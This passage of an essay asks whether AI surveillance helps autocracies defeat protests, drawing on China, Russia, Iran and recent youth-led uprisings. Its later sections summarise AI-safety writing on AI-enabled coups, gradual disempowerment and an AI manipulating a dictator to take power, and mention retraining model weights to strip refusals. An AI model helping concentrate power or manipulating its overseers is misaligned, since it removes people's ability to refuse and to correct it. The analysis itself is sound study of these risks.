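This repression was selective and easy to carry out, but it had little to do with machine learning. Officials already knew who the depositors were, and the code let them confine people without arresting them. It only delayed the protest. That July, depositors gathered outside a bank building in the provincial capital, where men in plain clothes beat them. People across China also learned from the episode that officials could use a public health tool for political purposes.

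In October 2022 a protester hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked China's Covid lockdowns and called for the removal of the "dictator" Xi Jinping. The following month a fire in an apartment block killed ten people in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had kept the victims from escaping. Crowds protested in cities across the country, in what became known as the White Paper protests. Many of them held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for censorship software to detect. Some protesters demanded that Xi and the Party give up power.

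The protests spread even though China had more surveillance than any other country. Carrozza and colleagues point out that anger over lockdowns had been building for months, and that people can briefly see one another's complaints online before censors remove them. The lockdowns had also given hundreds of millions of people the same grievance. In terms of Granovetter's thresholds, people needed less reassurance that others agreed with them, because they could see their neighbors living under the same rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that a system designed to pick out individuals works poorly when large numbers of ordinary people act on a shared frustration.

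The surveillance was more useful to the state after the protests, so someone in a Shanghai crowd may have been fairly safe that evening but at much greater risk a week later. Police detained or pressured some of the participants, and several protesters said officers had apparently traced them through their phones.

On December 7 the government abandoned most of its zero-COVID policy, which had aimed to stamp out every outbreak. The protests, which had peaked only ten days earlier, may have contributed, but the government was already loosening the policy and had other reasons to end it. It had shortened quarantines and relaxed other rules on November 11, two weeks before the crowds came out. The Omicron variant spread so easily that infections reached record numbers despite the lockdowns, and suppressing them would have required confining even more people. Local governments were running out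 of money for testing, and the economy was suffering.

The economic strain had been building for most of the year, so it explains why the policy had to end better than why it ended that week. The spread of the virus probably mattered most, since it made the policy unworkable whether or not anyone protested. The protests may still have made the reversal earlier and more abrupt, because another round of lockdowns now carried a political risk as well as a financial one. The Party doesn't publish its deliberations, so we can't say with confidence how much each cause contributed.

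Whatever share of the credit the protesters deserve for the policy change, the regime stayed in place, so by Chenoweth's standard they did not succeed. The A4 protests are good evidence that AI surveillance can't always stop crowds from protesting in an autocracy, but much weaker evidence about whether such crowds could bring down the regime.

### Russia and Iran

Russia comes closer to what the theory of early arrests predicts. Moscow's metro has a large network of facial recognition cameras, and nearly anyone going to a demonstration in the city center is likely to pass some. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, has documented police using cameras to find people after the 2021 protests against the jailing of opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Since then, police have also stopped known activists in the metro on days they expected protests.

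Identifying a known person at a ticket barrier is much easier than predicting which of several million passengers will become a dissident. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who are generally skeptical about AI's power, accept that it can confirm the identity of someone the state already suspects. That may be enough to stop a protest if the suspects are the people who would protest first.

One person the metro's system identified was Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man demonstration in 2019. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his right to privacy by using facial recognition without strict legal safeguards. By then Russia no longer recognized the court's authority, so the judgment was unlikely to change anything in Moscow, but it set a precedent for the countries that still accept the court.

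Russia's opposition has been weak since 2021 largely for reasons other than the cameras. The state had imprisoned Navalny and dismantled his organization. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it made criticism of the war a crime, and riot police arrested thousands at demonstrations. Many other opponents left the country. Facial recognition may have made this repression more effective, but the same people faced prison with or without it. Comparing Moscow with Russian cities that had few such cameras would be more informative than looking at the national outcome.

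Iran's "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022 after a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. The authorities put down the protests by force and then, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who weren't covering their hair. Many women kept defying the headscarf law in public.

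This failure is revealing because the task suited the technology. The offense was visible, and the government had photographs of its citizens on file. The cameras made women easier to identify, but no easier to punish in large numbers. When a great many women break the same rule, the government must either penalize all of them, at the risk of serious political damage, or let most of them go.

A much larger uprising followed in January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in the biggest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. The regime survived by shooting protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the security forces used live ammunition, that foreign Shia militias took part, and that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". Any death toll on this scale is uncertain, especially since the government also cut off the internet, but even a tenth of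 that number would make it one of the worst massacres of protesters in recent decades.

Cebul and Pinckney's theory implies that a regime with good surveillance should rarely have to give such orders. Iran's rulers gave them, and enough of their forces stayed loyal and obeyed to defeat the revolt through mass killing. The presence of foreign fighters fits Chenoweth's observation that autocrats borrow forces with no ties to the crowd. Someone who thinks AI surveillance is decisive could fairly reply that Iran's system was too weak to count, since the government had set it up to enforce a dress code rather than to find organizers. But then Iran can't serve as an example of AI defeating a revolt either.

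### Governments that fell

If AI surveillance is a large part of why revolts fail, recent successes should come mostly from countries with little of it. Three governments that fell to youth-led protest seem to fit this pattern. Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country in August 2024, and the governments of Nepal and Madagascar fell in September and October 2025.

Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar aren't known for AI surveillance on anything near China's scale, although little is publicly known about what their police had or how they used it. Bangladesh had an agency that intercepted phone and internet traffic, and Hasina's government shut down the internet for days during the protests. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, which helped set off the uprising that toppled it. The shutdown and the ban were blunt measures that don't need AI,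 and Nepali activists got around the ban well enough to choose an interim government on the chat platform Discord. Madagascar is one of the world's poorest countries, and power cuts were among the protesters' main complaints.

This pattern is what we would expect if AI surveillance mattered, but the governments of Bangladesh, Madagascar and Nepal also lacked other things that keep rulers in power, especially dependable soldiers. Bangladesh's security forces killed hundreds of people in July 2024, which brought out even more protesters, and the army then declined to enforce a curfew against them. In Madagascar, an elite army unit sided with the protesters. Nepal was an elected democracy, so its government's fall is weak evidence of how an autocracy with the same equipment would have fared.

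Governments that survived similar protests did so mostly by force. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* reports that Kenya's security forces killed dozens of people in 2024 and dozens more in 2025, and abducted many young activists. Morocco arrested thousands. Tanzania's crackdown after its election in late 2025 killed more than a thousand people. Bangladesh's government killed fewer people than Tanzania's, but it fell. What soldiers were willing to do next probably explains the difference better than surveillance cameras do.

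The protesters' age may also be part of the explanation. In a study of 209 nonviolent campaigns from 1990 to 2020, cited in the essay, campaigns were over twice as likely to succeed when people under 30 made up more than half of the front line as when they made up less than a tenth. Young people may be more committed or inventive, but they may also be more likely to join movements that already look likely to win.

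It isn't clear how many of the three should count as victories for nonviolent revolt. In Nepal, rioters overtook a peaceful march, and the next day a crowd burned down the parliament building and the homes of prominent politicians. Dozens of people died. Madagascar's protests also began peacefully and became more chaotic after police used tear gas and rubber bullets, but a military coup finally removed President Andry Rajoelina. Unarmed revolt has been recovering since 2024 if both count as successful nonviolent campaigns. But if Nepal's counts as a violent uprising and Madagascar's as a coup, only Bangladesh is left, and some protesters there also fought the police.

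## Arguments about what more capable AI will do for autocrats

Police in these cases used AI mainly to match faces, track phones and apply simple rules. More capable systems could do much more for a ruler, but there is little data on how they would affect revolts, so predictions rest largely on argument.

### The case that AI favors tyranny

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (The Atlantic, 2018) that democracies outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they were better at processing information. The Soviet Union sent information to the center, where nobody could analyze it fast enough to make good decisions, while the United States left most decisions to many people and institutions. He thought machine learning could reverse this advantage because it works better with more data. A government that puts everything about a billion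 people into one database will get better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has partial records on a million.

Central processing would also make people easier to watch. In SpotMedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari points out that Nicolae Ceauşescu's secret police in communist Romania had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, but still couldn't track everyone all the time. A future dictator could use phones, cameras and drones to watch people, and AI to analyze what they record.

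In 2018 Harari expected AI to obey its masters and never rebel, but he has since come to see it as a danger to dictators too. In the interview, which is about his book *Nexus* (2024), he says autocrats have usually had more to fear from their subordinates than from the public, and that a ruler who gives AI too much power could become its puppet. An AI trying to take over a democracy would have to deal with courts, legislatures and newspapers, while in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one paranoid person. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book, quotes his description of dictators as "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". This gives dictators a reason to be careful, but it shouldn't comfort protesters much, because they wouldn't gain the power a dictator lost to AI.

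In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, the political scientist Larry Diamond (2019) warned that AI and other digital tools could produce a "postmodern totalitarianism", and pointed to China's growing projects of surveillance and social control. The most famous of these is the social credit system, which Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in the Foreign Affairs article *Spirals of Delusion*, describe as messy and closer to American credit scoring than to an all-seeing surveillance system. Xinjiang comes much closer to what Diamond feared, though the state needed a huge number of officials there as well as software.

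### Rulers who look competent

Some autocrats may not need to watch everyone, because few people want to overthrow them. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many modern rulers survive by convincing the public that they are competent. Most people can't judge this themselves, so they go by their living standards and the news. A small, well-informed group can tell when a ruler is incompetent, so he buys them off or silences them. He also hides his censorship and avoids open violence, because having to shoot people would make him look incompetent. Guriev and Treisman find that most dictators who came to power in the 1970s ruled by fear, but that spin had become more common among new dictators by the 2000s.

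This differs from preference falsification, in which people hide their opposition. Under a successful spin dictator, most people have no opposition to hide, so a few dissenters can't set off a cascade by speaking out. Control of information would then prevent revolts before the ruler needed surveillance. AI could help by tailoring propaganda to each reader or by burying criticism without anyone noticing. Farrell and colleagues doubt that algorithms can do much to change political beliefs, because algorithms struggle to get shoppers to choose one of two nearly identical products. But they were writing just before ChatGPT's release, about systems that choose what people see rather than systems that can argue with them.

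Recent violence by autocracies only partly fits Guriev and Treisman's theory. Vladimir Putin was once a leading example of a spin dictator, but since 2022 his government has openly jailed people for criticizing the war in Ukraine. The theory can explain this change, because a ruler whose economy slumps or whose war goes badly finds it hard to appear competent and has to rule by fear instead. Iran's government, which massacred protesters in January 2026, had never relied mainly on spin.

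The theory is better at explaining why revolts don't start than who wins them, because most attempts to remove a ruler come after spin has failed. If spin were improving everywhere, we would expect fewer new campaigns, but Chenoweth counted more of them in the 2010s than in any earlier decade.

### Frightened people and bad data

Farrell and colleagues think AI could make autocrats more ignorant. Governments learn from their mistakes when someone points them out. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties do this, but a dictator depends on officials whose careers may suffer if they report bad news. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials in Wuhan kept reporting "no new cases" until important local political meetings had ended. An AI system trained on such reports will learn the same falsehoods.

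AI can also create new biases. If police train a system on past arrests, it will flag people who resemble those they already arrested. The police will then arrest more of them, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the system's predictions. Minorities in a democracy can protest against this kind of bias with some chance of success, but in an autocracy the leaders may never hear about it.

Dictators can end up badly informed even without AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression protects a dictator for now but raises what he stands to lose later. He therefore promotes loyal subordinates over competent ones, and makes worse decisions as a result. AI would aggravate this if rulers trusted software more than nervous officials.

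The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested part of the argument. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content, according to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023). Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censors became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Frightened people avoid saying what they think, so the AI has few examples of the posts it is meant to catch. Giving it more censored posts barely helped, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved its accuracy considerably.

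*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), an article in the Journal of Democracy, also notes that AI built in autocracies benefits from data from democracies. The Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, thinks this data can only partly fill the gap, because people in China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad. Platforms therefore still employ human censors to judge ambiguous posts. Law advises Chinese dissidents on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that the censors' software can't learn their codes.

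But people and software together can censor a new topic quickly. In September 2025 a live broadcast picked up Xi Jinping and Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion in China spiked before censors suppressed it. Law describes a WeChat user whose private joke about immortality never reached the colleague he sent it to. The censors can't have had many earlier examples of that joke to train their software on.

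The data problem may also be smaller for newer models. A large language model has already learned from a great deal of uncensored text, and a censor can tell it what is newly forbidden. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how China uses language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent pre-emptively. Software can also detect that thousands of people have suddenly started sharing pictures of blank paper, even though a model might not understand why.

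If AI leaves rulers badly informed, that is a better reason to expect more revolts than to expect a larger share of them to succeed. An ignorant government is more likely to adopt policies that people hate and to be surprised by their anger, but it can still survive if its security forces obey. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power through a famine that killed tens of millions of people around 1960, which officials had made worse by exaggerating harvests.

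### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even much better AI won't free autocrats from what they call the calibration dilemma. If a system scores everyone by how dangerous they seem, someone must decide how high a score has to be before the police act. A low cutoff leads police to harass more harmless people, which creates new grievances, while a high one lets more real opponents go free.

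Harari's 2018 essay gives an example of a false positive. In 2017 a Palestinian laborer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the caption "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him before they realized the mistake.

False positives are a bigger problem when real opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real opponents. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand people it flags is therefore a real opponent. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

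That is too strong, because the police can check again. Suppose a second system, also 99 percent accurate, examines everyone the first one flagged, and a third examines everyone the second one flagged. If their mistakes are unrelated, the numbers fall quickly:

| Checks | Real opponents still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | about 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | about 100 |
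| 3 | 9.7 | about 1 |

A real opponent is 99 times as likely as a harmless person to fail each check, so each failed check multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a real opponent by 99. Those odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to nearly 10 to 1 after three checks.

In practice, different checks will wrongly flag some of the same people. A journalist who interviews dissidents may have suspicious contacts, phone records and travel, so every check will flag her. If 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent people are like her, about 1,000 will still be flagged however many checks the police run. The dilemma therefore depends on how rare opponents are, how much the errors overlap and how much further checks cost.

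The best independent check is often to send an officer to ask questions, which is expensive. At a day per case, the 10,000 cases would occupy about 45 officers for a year. A large city could manage that once, but not every week. AI agents could read the files much more cheaply, though they would probably repeat some of the first system's mistakes. It is unclear whether AI has saved autocrats money so far. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget.

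Police can also avoid much of the problem by not scanning everyone. If they start with 1,000 people who attended earlier protests, ten of whom are organizers, the same system will flag about ten organizers and ten innocent people. They can also vary the penalty, since canceling 10,000 people's train tickets probably wouldn't start a revolt, though arresting them might.

Identifying people who are already in a crowd doesn't require predicting who might become an opponent, as Anastasopoulos and Lian partly concede. But if the software wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of 30 million identity photographs will return about 30 wrong people for each protester. Phone records offer a nearly independent check. If only one in a thousand people in the database had a phone near the square that evening, the police will usually be left with only the right person, unless the protester left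 the phone at home.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more convincingly that people adapt. Once citizens learn which signals the police rely on, they change their routes, slang and apps, and a model trained on their earlier behavior becomes less useful. Officials adapt too, and may hide alerts when the leadership demands stability and inflate them when it demands vigilance.

### Movements with their own AI

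Activists can use AI as well. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian 2026) summarizes a workshop the Nonviolent Action Lab held on this in December 2025. In Belarus, activists ran a chatbot as a fake election candidate to protest limits on the real opposition. In Venezuela, AI newscasters reported on the government's 2024 crackdown in place of human presenters, who would have risked arrest.

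The participants were more interested in ordinary organizing work. AI can summarize what canvassers hear, or play the part of the government while a movement rehearses its plans. Chatbots can talk to supporters and later check whether they did what they promised. Organizers who tried this were surprised by how many people responded well despite knowing they were talking to a machine.

Relying on AI is also risky for activists. Language models invent facts and flatter their users, so a movement could act on a bad plan and get people killed. An internet shutdown cuts activists off from models that run in the cloud, and Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that sending data to a company's servers can expose them. Running an open model on their own computers would avoid both problems, but many of these models come from firms in autocracies and are hard to audit for hidden constraints.

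Some participants also worried that if AI does the routine chores, new organizers won't get the practice they need. This would worsen the weakness that Tufekci blames on social media, because an even smaller group could do the preparation.

Tools simpler than AI may be more useful for now. Waging Nonviolence's *Lessons for nonviolent activism in an era of digital authoritarianism* mentions encrypted and disappearing messages, and Russian activists who used lottery numbers to generate links to opposition websites that the censors hadn't blocked. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI helps movements win. The workshop's participants thought movements were behind their governments in using AI, and planned a rigorous evaluation of some promising tools for the fall and winter of 2026.

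### Replacing the people who can refuse

A regime that can identify its opponents still needs people to act against them. Some AI safety writers think AI could replace those people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, points out that people trying to seize power illegally have needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. AI that did the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle, especially if its makers built it to be loyal to one leader. The report is mainly about coups, including in democracies, but an autocrat facing a revolt needs the same cooperation.

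*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the economy. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, a ruler could ignore a general strike. Nobody would have to plan this shift to AI, because firms and governments would have their own reasons to replace people with cheaper machines.

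Replacing enforcers with machines could matter more than better surveillance because it would help a regime even after a huge crowd had formed. Chenoweth thinks big crowds win mainly by producing defections. If so, they would be much less effective against machines, which have no friends or relatives among the protesters.

A ruler wouldn't have to replace all his officers with machines. Suppose he has 50,000 officers and needs 20,000 of them to hold the capital, but only 30 percent would fire on a crowd. That gives him 15,000, so he falls. If machines reduce the number he needs to 10,000, he survives, even though his officers are no more loyal than before. AI can also help him control the officers who remain. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists help with "principal-agent loyalty problems", the difficulty of getting subordinates to do what the ruler wants, as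 one of AI's main advantages for autocrats.

AI will probably replace officials more easily than soldiers. Chenoweth and colleagues note that AI agents can already do complex work on their own, and a security ministry could use them to read files, draft charges or monitor its staff. Armies already use AI to help choose targets, and drones can kill people in a crowd. But to arrest people, search apartments, guard prisoners and hold buildings without human police, a government would need machines that can move and act reliably among people, and no government is known to have enough of them.

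One reply is that machines need engineers, mechanics and commanders, who can also refuse orders. With fewer people involved, each refusal would do more damage. But a ruler can pay and watch a few hundred specialists more easily than a whole army. The specialists might also overthrow him, which would be a coup rather than a victory for the protesters.

AI systems could also refuse to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build systems that won't assist a coup, and to stop any small group from having sole control of the most capable ones. These measures could protect a democracy whose AI companies are independent of its leader, but they would do much less in a country whose ruler controls the developers or can download a model's weights and retrain it to obey.

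Many autocrats, including Iran's, already have forces that will shoot protesters, so obedient machines might change little in those countries. They would matter most where forces refuse to shoot, as Bangladesh's army did in 2024. Successful revolts are often ones in which forces refused, so the machines could lower the success rate a great deal even if they made no difference in most countries.

Strikes would probably remain effective for longer than appeals to the police. A government could automate much of its riot policing while still depending on people to run its ports, power stations and hospitals. A movement that could get those workers to strike would still have leverage.
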